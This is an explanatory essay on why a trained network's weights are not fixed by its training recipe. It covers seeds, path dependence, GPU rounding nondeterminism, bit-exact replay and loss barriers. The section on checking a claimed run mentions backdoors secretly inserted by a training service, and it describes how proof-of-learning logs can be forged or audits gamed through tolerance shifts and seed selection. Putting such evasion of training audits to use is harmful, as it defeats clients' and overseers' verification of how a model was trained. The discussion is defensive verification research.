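# Why a trained neural network's behaviour is fixed by its weights but its weights are not fixed by its training recipe

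## Weights, training recipes and what it would mean to reconstruct a model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the function on a collection of examples, measures the errors, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. When training stops, the weights are fixed, and they determine what the network does with any input. The written description of the training procedure is a much weaker guide to the network's behaviour, because two teams can follow it exactly and end up with different weights, and sometimes with networks that behave differently. So a person who knows how a network was trained may still not know which network the training produced. How much of it that person can reconstruct depends on what counts as reconstruction.

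### The parts of a training recipe

A neural network is usually written as y = f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of a photograph or text converted to numbers, and the output y might be a score for each word that could come next. The weights, or parameters, θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the form of f, meaning which additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations happen and in what order. The architecture and weights together specify the complete function.

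Training needs a data set of examples and an objective, which specifies what counts as doing well on them. The loss L(θ) turns the objective into one number, and a lower loss means a better fit. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), lists for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient afresh and moves again:

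θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. On a big data set the full gradient costs too much, so each step uses a minibatch, a small group of examples from a shuffled copy of the data. One pass through everything is an epoch. The optimiser is the exact rule that converts gradients into weight changes, and the formula above is the simplest such rule. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose beforehand, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers.

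Gradient descent also needs starting weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a common practice of drawing each one at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that depends on how many connections feed into the layer. Many recipes add data augmentation, altering each example at random to get more use from the same data. The random numbers for all of this come from a generator, an algorithm that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. "A different seed" can mean different starting weights, a different data order or both, so a claim about seeds means little unless the reader knows which of these changed.

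A training recipe consists of the architecture, objective, optimiser, hyperparameters and data set. One execution of the recipe is a run, the sequence of weight settings during a run is its trajectory, and a saved copy of the weights at some moment is a checkpoint. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since anyone running the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value. In their view, training is hard to understand because it is complex. The rules are all visible, but their combined effect over many steps is hard to predict.

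### Training as a map from starting weights to final weights

Each training step takes the current weights and returns new ones. Chain T steps together and the whole of training becomes a single map, which Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use to study how small changes spread. In slightly simplified notation:

θ_T = 𝒯(θ_0; ξ_1, …, ξ_T)

The starting weights are θ_0 and the final weights are θ_T. Each ξ_t contains everything else that influences step t: which examples are in the minibatch, how augmentation alters them, and small hardware effects. The recipe fixes 𝒯 but not θ_0 or the ξ_t, because it gives only a probability distribution for the starting weights and an instruction to shuffle the data.

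A network with two weights, f(x; θ) = w₂w₁x, is small enough to follow by hand. If the target output equals the input, the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², so any of the infinitely many pairs of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting point. Simon and colleagues describe a conservation law for linear networks of this kind, exact in the limit of very small steps. Here it means that w₁² − w₂² keeps its initial value throughout training. Gradient descent from (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49), while the same recipe started from (0, 2) ends near (0.49, 2.06). Both pairs compute exactly the same function, but larger networks trained with the same recipe from different starting points are not guaranteed to do so.

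Training is a fixed map with random inputs, so a recipe describes a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this point by distinguishing a model "artifact", the particular set of weights that somebody tested, from the "procedure" that produced it. Their example is BERT, a language model that thousands of papers had examined, mostly through a few public checkpoints. A finding about one of those checkpoints might reflect BERT's design or an accident of that run, and testing one checkpoint cannot show which. They therefore trained 25 BERT models with different starting weights and data orders. They define the procedure's score as the average of L(s) over all seeds, where L(s) is the score of the model trained with seed s, and estimate it by averaging over the available runs.

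An average can still mislead about what a single run will produce. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models on one recipe, varying only the starting weights and the data order. Five converged, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other three did not converge and finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The mean of all eight is about 23, but no run finished at that value. Describing what this recipe produces requires the shape of the distribution, including the three failures in eight runs.

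Researchers often don't rerun a recipe to see how much its score varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its project had been ranking recipes by single scores, on the untested assumption that running a recipe twice would give the same score. When the researchers varied only the seed, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that papers usually report. *The FID Lottery* (2026) makes a similar comparison for image generators, which also draw random numbers each time they produce a picture. Across 25 runs of one recipe, retraining moved a standard image-quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from a fixed model did. Generating more pictures from the same model does not reduce the variation caused by retraining.

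Recording only some of what the recipe leaves out does very little to narrow the distribution of models it can produce. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gave starting weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds, then varied one seed at a time while holding the other two fixed, across 4,000 image-classifier runs per condition. With 64 epochs of training, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything varied. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) divides the sources of variation into algorithmic ones (such as starting weights and shuffling) and implementation ones (hardware and software). It also reports earlier work which found that the effects are not additive, so researchers must control all the sources or may as well control none.

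### Three things "reconstruct" can mean

*Replaying* a run means repeating it so exactly that it produces the same weights. This requires a complete record of the recipe, the starting weights, the exact batch order, every other random draw, and the software and hardware details that affect rounding. With such a record, a replay can succeed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs of 10,000 steps on ordinary processors (CPUs) ended with identical weights once the researchers removed all randomness from the training algorithm. Using the same seeds may not be enough on the graphics processors common in machine learning. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) found that repeated runs on these processors can still produce different models, even with the same seeds and batches.

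*Rerunning* a recipe is less ambitious. It aims for an equivalent model, so someone has to specify which properties must match and how closely. *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on a question-answering method, reports both a replay attempt and a set of reruns. Three runs with differently grouped and ordered training questions scored 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. The replay attempt, which reused the first run's training file, scored 0.5333, a shift of 0.0010. The ratio between those two figures is rough because there were only three seeds and one repeat. The method's average gain over its main baseline was 0.0191, so the runs are interchangeable for deciding whether it beats the baseline, but not for comparing two methods that differ by 0.005.

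*Deriving* a model means reasoning from the recipe to what the trained network contains, without training it. This is easy in the two-weight example, where the data and the loss show that the product of the weights will be 1, and the conservation law and the starting point then give the exact pair. Simon and colleagues say that mathematics fully captures learning in some simplified systems, including deep linear networks. For networks of practical size, they expect a coarser theory of aggregate statistics such as the overall loss. They do not want a description of everything, which they compare to a map as large as the territory. A theory of aggregate statistics would leave most questions about a particular network's contents unanswered, such as which method it uses to add two numbers.

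The derivation could take more than one form. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, imagine two candidate mechanisms that both solve a task and ask which of them training is more likely to produce. If the answer follows from inspecting the candidates, say because training favours the one with fewer parts, they call the inductive bias "closed form". (An inductive bias, like the implicit bias of a training procedure, is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.) The alternative derivation starts to resemble running the training, because it works out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns in the next tenth given what it already has, and so on to the end.

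Whether a model can be reconstructed depends on what reconstruction means. Replay is possible in principle, and people have done it. Rerunning reproduces only some properties. Derivation works in toy cases and for certain averages, but is mostly infeasible for the contents of a large model.

### Determinism, predictability and intelligibility

A network can be a fixed function without its behaviour being predictable or intelligible. A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, predictable if someone can know the output without running it, and intelligible if someone can explain why it produced that output.

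Cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, are a standard example of systems that are deterministic but can be hard to predict. Even when the rule is known, in some cases nobody knows a quicker way to find the thousandth state than to compute the 999 before it. Deep learning has a famous example of predictability without intelligibility. Within a family of architectures, the loss on fresh data falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and network size grow, so engineers can forecast it before training. Simon and colleagues regard these scaling laws as some of the best evidence that a theory of deep learning is coming, but say that nobody yet knows why the curves have the shape they do. A program can also be perfectly intelligible without being predictable, as when it simulates coin flips and no one can predict the next one.

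The three questions arise twice, once for the trained network f and once for the training map 𝒯. Kwok and colleagues note that when every ξ is held fixed, the outcome of training depends only on θ_0, so training is deterministic. But they also find that if one of two copies of a network is changed very slightly early in training, the copies end up far apart even though they are trained under identical conditions afterwards. Because 𝒯 is deterministic, a training run can be replayed, but determinism doesn't provide a way to get the result without running the training.

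In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conflates determinism with intelligibility. He repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that engineers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the algorithm, and the internal mechanisms emerge from these. He then contrasts such systems with "ordinary deterministic software". But a network with fixed weights is as deterministic as a payroll program, apart from deliberate sampling and rounding effects. The difference that matters for his argument is that the network is harder to understand. A programmer wrote the payroll program's behaviour on purpose and can point to the line responsible, whereas nobody wrote the network's mechanisms. Amodei also holds that people who do not understand those mechanisms cannot meaningfully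 predict harmful behaviour. That seems right for rare behaviour that no test has yet triggered, but too strong as a general rule, because engineers forecast loss curves well without being able to explain them.

### Path dependence

How far a recipe narrows down the trained model depends partly on path dependence, a term Hebbar and Hubinger use for how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, including the training dynamics. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can alter how the final model handles unfamiliar inputs, and what the network learns early constrains what it learns later. When it is low, different training runs produce much the same model, and an observer can largely ignore the order of events during training.

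The definition covers several separate questions. Do runs with different seeds produce different results? Do the variants fall into a few distinct types or spread along a continuum? Does a half-trained checkpoint predict how the finished model will turn out? Do circuits, the connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, survive from early training to the end? Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the answers are correlated, but say they have no proof and that the properties could vary independently. For example, they leave open whether networks that stay consistent during one run also tend to differ more between runs.

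A model can thus be path-dependent in one property and not in another. In the two-weight network, for example, the final weights depend entirely on where training started, but the function the network computes does not depend on it at all, except from special starts such as (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes and the weights never move. The degree of path dependence in larger systems is in dispute. In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk argued that path dependence is a property of particular training processes and that one should not expect a single answer for all of machine learning, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk also pointed out that a few reruns that behave differently are enough to show that a process is path-dependent, whereas showing the opposite would require establishing that two models with different weights are equivalent on practically every input.

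## How weights fix the outputs, and how a complete record fixes the weights

A forward pass is one evaluation of a trained network. The input numbers go through the layers in turn, each layer multiplies and adds according to its weights, and the last layer gives the output.

### A forward pass by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and three outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own two weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose one hidden unit has weights (1, 0.5), the other has (1, −1), and the input is (1, 2):

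h₁ = max(0, 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2

h₂ = max(0, 1 × 1 − 1 × 2) = 0

The output layer multiplies and adds in the same way but keeps negative totals. With weights (1, 3), (0.5, −1) and (0, 2), it turns the hidden values (2, 0) into the outputs 2, 1 and 0. The ten weights and the input determine the outputs, so anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get the same result.

A language model does this with billions of weights and more elaborate layers. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the toy network's vocabulary were just "red", "blue" and "green", their logits would be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

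p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is a setting outside the network. At T = 1, "red" gets a probability of 0.665, "blue" 0.245 and "green" 0.090. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of "red" to 0.867.

Once the logits are computed, separate code picks the token without using the weights. Under greedy decoding, also called a temperature of zero, the code always picks the most probable token, which here is "red". Under sampling, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "red" if the number is below 0.665, "blue" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "green" otherwise. A draw of 0.70 gives "blue". The program then appends the token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

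So when a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the network may have computed exactly the same probabilities both times until the random draws led to different tokens. The draws can be repeated, because they come from a generator with a seed. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the sampling and doesn't prevent small numerical differences in the forward pass.

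### Why answers vary with sampling off

Greedy decoding ought to give the same answer every time, and on most commercial services it doesn't. The explanation starts with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

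In the upper line, 10²⁰ is so large that adding 0.1 to it changes none of the digits the computer keeps. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Some operations on a graphics processor (GPU), called atomic adds, accumulate a sum in whatever order the GPU's many cores happen to finish. This is the usual explanation for why the order would change between two identical requests, but He points out that the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic adds. When he ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the outputs of whole models were also bitwise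 identical as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the division of work between GPUs stayed fixed, except where the software used atomic operations.

The batch does change, because a server handles requests from several users together and their number varies. The program that carries out an operation on the GPU, called a kernel, divides its work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one row of numbers from end to end. In a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This groups the additions differently, which changes the rounding. He multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix on its own, then as part of a 2,048-row batch, and got different results for that row.

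Server load therefore affects each user's answer. The number of other requests changes the last digits of the logits, although no information leaks between requests. A network with fixed weights is still deterministic if "the same input" means the same whole batch, run on the same hardware and software. A user, however, controls only one request in the batch and cannot see the others.

To measure the effect, He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Each continuation became part of the input to the next forward pass, where further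 rounding differences could split the completions again.

He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each row in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. For the three kinds of operation that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), he could no longer choose the fastest way to split the work for each batch. His matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its speed. On a smaller model, a test load of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with his first deterministic version and 42 seconds after he improved the attention kernel. He had not put much effort into optimisation, so these figures probably overstate the necessary slowdown.

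The damage also depends on how many digits the computer keeps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They compared three number formats: BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits after the leading digit, FP16, which keeps 10, and the 32-bit FP32, which keeps 23. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. On the mathematics test AIME'24, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or about three of the test's 30 problems, and zero in FP32. On MATH500, a much larger test, the BF16 figure was 1.04 points.

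The text of the answers was less stable than the scores. On MATH500, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues traced this to tokens with nearly equal probabilities. For example, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Reasoning models often face such near-ties, and because their outputs are long, one changed token can alter a lot of the text after it.

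Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order to the scheduling of parallel threads, but He quotes their sentence as an example of the incomplete explanation. Their data fit his account just as well, because they compared different configurations rather than repeated runs of the same one. Of the two remedies, higher precision makes flips rare but does not rule them out, and running everything in FP32 doubles the memory and time. Batch-invariant kernels rule out flips caused by batch size, but a different type of GPU can still give different results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system that removes the dependence on GPU type too, by restricting all arithmetic to operations that every GPU rounds in the same way.

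Serving software now offers batch invariance, mostly as an option. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, it is a beta feature that the operator has to switch on, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The feature covers recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers warn that it may reduce speed. According to *Detent* (2026), SGLang, another popular serving program, has a deterministic mode that builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into everything from initial training to serving, with what it calls minimal overhead. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that the pictures image generators produce also depend on the batch, even when the seed is fixed, and its authors know of no equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated for these generators.

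These rounding differences can also disturb training. In reinforcement learning, a serving program generates answers and a separate training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. The standard method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities to the same tokens, but the probabilities differ slightly when the programs use different kernels. In He's test on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when he ignored this mismatch. It didn't collapse when he made the two programs agree to the last bit, or when he corrected for the mismatch statistically.

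### What a complete record must hold

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that computes the gradient by working from the last layer to the first, and an update to the weights. All of this is arithmetic too. In the notation of the training map, θ_0 and the ξ_t determine θ_T, provided that the ξ_t include every detail that affects rounding. A record that is complete enough for a bit-exact replay has to contain:

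- the code, with the architecture, loss, optimiser, hyperparameters and number formats;
- the data, byte for byte, and the order in which the examples enter each step;
- the starting weights, or the seed and the exact generator that produces them;
- all later random draws, such as those for dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training;
- the optimiser's internal state, such as its running averages of past gradients, if the replay starts from a checkpoint;
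- the order of additions in every sum, which in practice means the software versions, the kernels and the way the work is divided among GPUs;
- the type of processor, unless the software forces all types to round alike.

Recording the seed is not enough to reproduce the random numbers used in training, because they also depend on the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. NVIDIA GPUs also differ among themselves. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that a random-number function in PyTorch, the standard deep learning library, gave identical results on five GPU types when generating up to 40,960 numbers at a time, but at 40,961 one of the five diverged. Conventional data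 loaders also produce a different batch order when the number of machines changes.

Dividing the work differently across GPUs is enough to break a replay. Large models need many GPUs, and each GPU often computes only part of a sum. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and could repeat the run bit for bit. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, some of the model's greedy predictions differed before training began. In MXFP4, a new 4-bit format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in BF16. Formats that make training cheaper may therefore also make it harder to replay.

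Many systems time several kernels for the same operation and keep the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change the order of additions and break a replay, even if nobody has changed anything. Some standard kernels for the backward pass also do use atomic adds, which is a further problem. DeepSeek's engineers found them in the backward pass of attention, so they gave each group of cores its own storage for partial sums and then added these up in a fixed order.

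The type of GPU also matters. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version, the same seed and PyTorch's deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types did not. The official guarantees are narrow for this reason. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's deterministic mode is guaranteed to give repeatable results only within one release on one platform, and it stops with an error when it has no deterministic version of an operation.

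One of two ways around these problems is to fix the order of every sum, as Donaghy and colleagues do. Their company, Gensyn, wrote a library that adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor, rounds at the same points, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an optimised PyTorch version, and partly for this reason they used only a tenth as many tokens as were used to train a comparable open model.

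Rhyner and colleagues instead make the order irrelevant. If no step of a sum needs rounding, every order gives the same total, just as 3 + 5 + 9 is 17 in any order. Products of 4-bit numbers have very few significant digits, and GPUs usually add them in FP32, which has room for 24 binary digits. For each sum, CertiSum checks whether every possible partial total is certain to fit. If so, the GPU's fast result is already exact. Otherwise, the program recomputes the sum exactly. In their measurements, 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results passed the check. Attention and most of the weight-gradient calculations skip it and use the exact method directly. Over 200 training steps, the weights matched bit for bit between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. That is a short run, but a proof that sums which pass the check are exact also supports the case for longer ones.

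| Method | What can vary between identical runs | Reported extra cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode of Megatron Core, an NVIDIA training library, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Nothing | 2% | Ordinary training |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, division of work, AMD or NVIDIA | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs | The same 4-bit training without exact sums |
| OPEN-1B | Number of GPUs, and NVIDIA, Apple or ordinary processors for the replay | 5.2–6.8 times the running time | Optimised PyTorch in BF16 |

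The baselines differ, so the overheads are only roughly comparable. Still, repeating a run on an identical setup adds little overhead, and the overhead tends to rise with the range of hardware on which the replay has to match.

### Checking a claimed run by replaying it

A replay can also be evidence of how a model was trained. Suppose a company pays a service to train a model and suspects that the service cut the training short or secretly added examples that create a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). If a third party can replay the run and get the same weights, the service did what it claimed.

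Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log of checkpoints, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier picks stretches of the log, starts from the weights θ_i at the beginning of a stretch, and repeats the training on the logged data x_i. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the test for a valid log as

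d(θ_(i+1), g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

where g is the training update, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is a tolerance. The scheme needs the tolerance because an honest replay on different hardware will not match exactly.

The tolerance ε can also be exploited. The verifier starts each stretch from the logged weights, so a dishonest trainer could shift the weights by a little less than ε in every stretch, and the shifts could add up. Srivastava and colleagues report that several later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed how to forge such logs. A smaller ε makes forgery harder but causes the verifier to reject more honest trainers. The logs are also large, with each step taking 2.78 GB to save the weights of GPT-2, a small language model.

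Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance on the weights. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually erases the differences between GPUs. Rounding fails when two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the target were whole numbers, 2.4999 on one GPU would become 2 and 2.5001 on another would become 3. So the trainer logs which way it rounded whenever a value is near a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice. They tested this on an image classifier with 23 million weights and on further training of GPT-2, which has 117 million. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 values per step, and the final weights matched exactly for every pairing of three GPU types.

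With exact matches, the two sides can compare hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if any weight changes. The trainer hashes every checkpoint, then combines the hashes in pairs to build a tree with one fingerprint at the top for the entire run. If the auditor's top fingerprint differs, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, and a judge reruns only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. In a prototype, this slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by 1.3 to 1.7. Cryptographic proofs of training don't require trust in an auditor, but they are far slower. One such system needed 22 minutes for a single step on a small image network, where the replay method took 6 seconds.

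A cheating trainer could still exploit the rounding log. If n values lie near a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ combinations of rounding and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer little power, because every such model still comes from the agreed data and settings. In their tests, changing the GPU moved the final weights by an average distance of 1.1, while changing the data order moved them by 133.2. They argue that a client who would accept any data order has little reason to worry about the rounding. But a trainer who may choose the data order probably has a much wider choice of models, given the same figures. It could train with many seeds, publish the run it prefers, and pass every audit. The client can prevent this by fixing the seed in advance.

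OPEN-1B also uses exact matching. Its makers published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that anyone can replay a step on a home computer. A full replay on one machine is infeasible, so they hope many volunteers will each certify some of the run's roughly 85,000 steps. A successful audit would show that the weights came from the published data and code, but not that the data are harmless. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still have biases.

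### A short description that takes a long time to run

A complete record amounts to a computer program that outputs the weights, and that program can be far shorter than the weights. In the GPT-2 test, the training text was 1.1 million tokens long, or about 2 MB at two bytes per token, while the 117 million weights take up 468 MB in FP32. Anyone who already has the public GPT-2 model could therefore specify the new weights with a few megabytes of text, some code and a seed. If a short program also generates the training data, as when a network learns arithmetic from random sums, the whole description may fit in a few kilobytes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so the length of a complete record is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, even if the weights look random.

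A complete training record can be larger than the weights it fixes. OPEN-1B's 400 billion training tokens would fill at least 800 GB at two bytes each, while its weights would fill only about 3.2 GB in a 16-bit format. For large language models, the code and the seed are a short description of the weights only for someone who already has the data.

In either case, computing the weights from the description is slow. The gradient at step 50,000 depends on the weights after step 49,999, which depend on the step before, and so on back to the start. Many GPUs can share the work within a step, but they can't start a later step until the earlier ones are done. Volunteers can audit different parts of OPEN-1B's training at the same time only because the published checkpoints give them the intermediate weights, and a record that includes all those checkpoints is no longer short. Training took 27.8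 days on 48 GPUs, so one of those GPUs would need more than three and a half years at the same pace.

A formula gives the best weights for a linear regression without any training steps, and there is a comparable result for infinitely wide networks. For the finite networks that people use, nobody knows a general method that produces the final weights without carrying out the steps, although nobody has proved that there isn't one. Engineers find faster ways to train an equally good network, but a faster recipe leads to different weights.

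## How training enlarges small differences

Rounding in the standard 32-bit format changes a weight by less than one part in ten million. In many networks, a difference that small between two copies grows during training, even though both use the same examples and reduce the same loss. Eventually their predictions differ about as often as those of networks that started from unrelated weights.

### The growth rule

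Suppose a network has a single weight w, and a second copy of it starts at w + δ, where δ is tiny. Gradient descent moves the first copy by −ηL′(w) and the second by −ηL′(w + δ), where L′ is the slope of the loss. Because δ is tiny, the second slope is close to L′(w) + hδ, where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Subtract one update from the other and the shared part cancels:

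δ_(t+1) ≈ (1 − ηh) δ_t

So each step multiplies the gap by about 1 − ηh. At the bottom of a valley the curvature h is positive, and with a moderate learning rate η the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap shrinks. If ηh is greater than 2, the gap grows, because each step overshoots the valley floor so far that the copies land further apart. The gap also grows at any learning rate where h is negative, as on top of a ridge.

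The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 has two valleys, at w = +1 and w = −1, where it is zero, and a hump of height 1/4 between them at w = 0. Its slope is w³ − w and its curvature h is 3w² − 1, so h is −1 at the top of the hump and 2 at the bottom of each valley. With η = 0.1, a step multiplies a small gap by about 1.1 near the top of the hump and by about 0.8 near the bottom of a valley.

If one copy starts at +0.000001 and the other at −0.000001, the gap between them grows by about 10% a step, from 0.000002 to about 0.0002 after 50 steps and 0.03 after 100. Since 1.1 to the power of 145 is about a million, the copies are well down opposite sides of the hump by step 145, at roughly +0.73 and −0.73. By step 160 they are within 0.02 of +1 and −1. Someone who knew a copy's starting weight to five decimal places couldn't have predicted which valley it would reach.

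Two copies that start on the same side of the hump end up in the same place. If they start at +0.000001 and +0.000002, the gap between them again grows by about 10% a step and reaches about 0.27, but then it shrinks by about a fifth per step as both copies settle at +1. So a period of growth leads to different results only if the copies also end up on different sides of a ridge.

In a network with many weights, the curvature is a matrix H, called the Hessian. Kwok and colleagues derive that each step multiplies the gap by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, so the gap's growth factor depends on its direction in weight space. If no step stretches any gap by more than a factor g, the gap after T steps is at most g^T times its original size. This limit rises exponentially with T if g is even slightly above 1, so the linear approximation allows exponential growth but doesn't guarantee it.

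Linear models are a useful check on the rule because, with the standard classification loss, they have no negative curvature anywhere. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports an experiment that changed one starting weight of such a model by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows. The altered model stayed very close to the original throughout training and made the same predictions on the test set. After one hidden layer was added, the same change made accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

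### Loss barriers and basins

Distance alone doesn't show whether two trained networks lie in the same valley. Researchers therefore compute the loss at points along the straight line between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, and look for a hump. The height of the hump is the loss barrier:

B(θ, θ′) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

The subtracted terms are a straight-line blend of the losses at the two endpoints. In the example above, the barrier between +1 and −1 is 1/4, the height of the hump. Two networks with no barrier between them are in the same basin. The barrier matters to engineers who merge models by averaging their weights, because the average is the midpoint of the line between those weights.

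Two networks can behave identically even when there is a loss barrier between them. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x computes the same function at (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06). At their midpoint, about (1.28, 1.28), the product of the weights is 1.63 instead of 1, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² rises from zero to 0.39. Real networks have similar symmetries, such as the freedom to reorder neurons, so a barrier may only mean that two training runs reached the same function with different weights.

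### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out when the basin a run will end in becomes fixed. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random augmentation. They measured the barrier in error rate rather than loss, and counted the copies as connected if it was below 2%.

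When they split the run at the very start, only the smallest network passed, a classifier of handwritten digits with 266,000 weights. For the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits gave connected copies, and the split did not have to be very late:

| Network | Training images | Copies share a basin if split after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 1.5% of training |
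| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the pattern came from the state of the network at the split.

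But these copies received different data at every step after the split, so the experiment can't separate the network's sensitivity to a small difference from the effect of the new differences that kept being added.

### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues removed the ongoing noise from training to isolate the effect of a single small change. In their "spawn-and-perturb" design, they trained a network to step t, copied it, added a small change to one copy, and then trained both copies on the same batches with the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the copies finished identical, so any barrier between them at the end of training must come from the change at step t.

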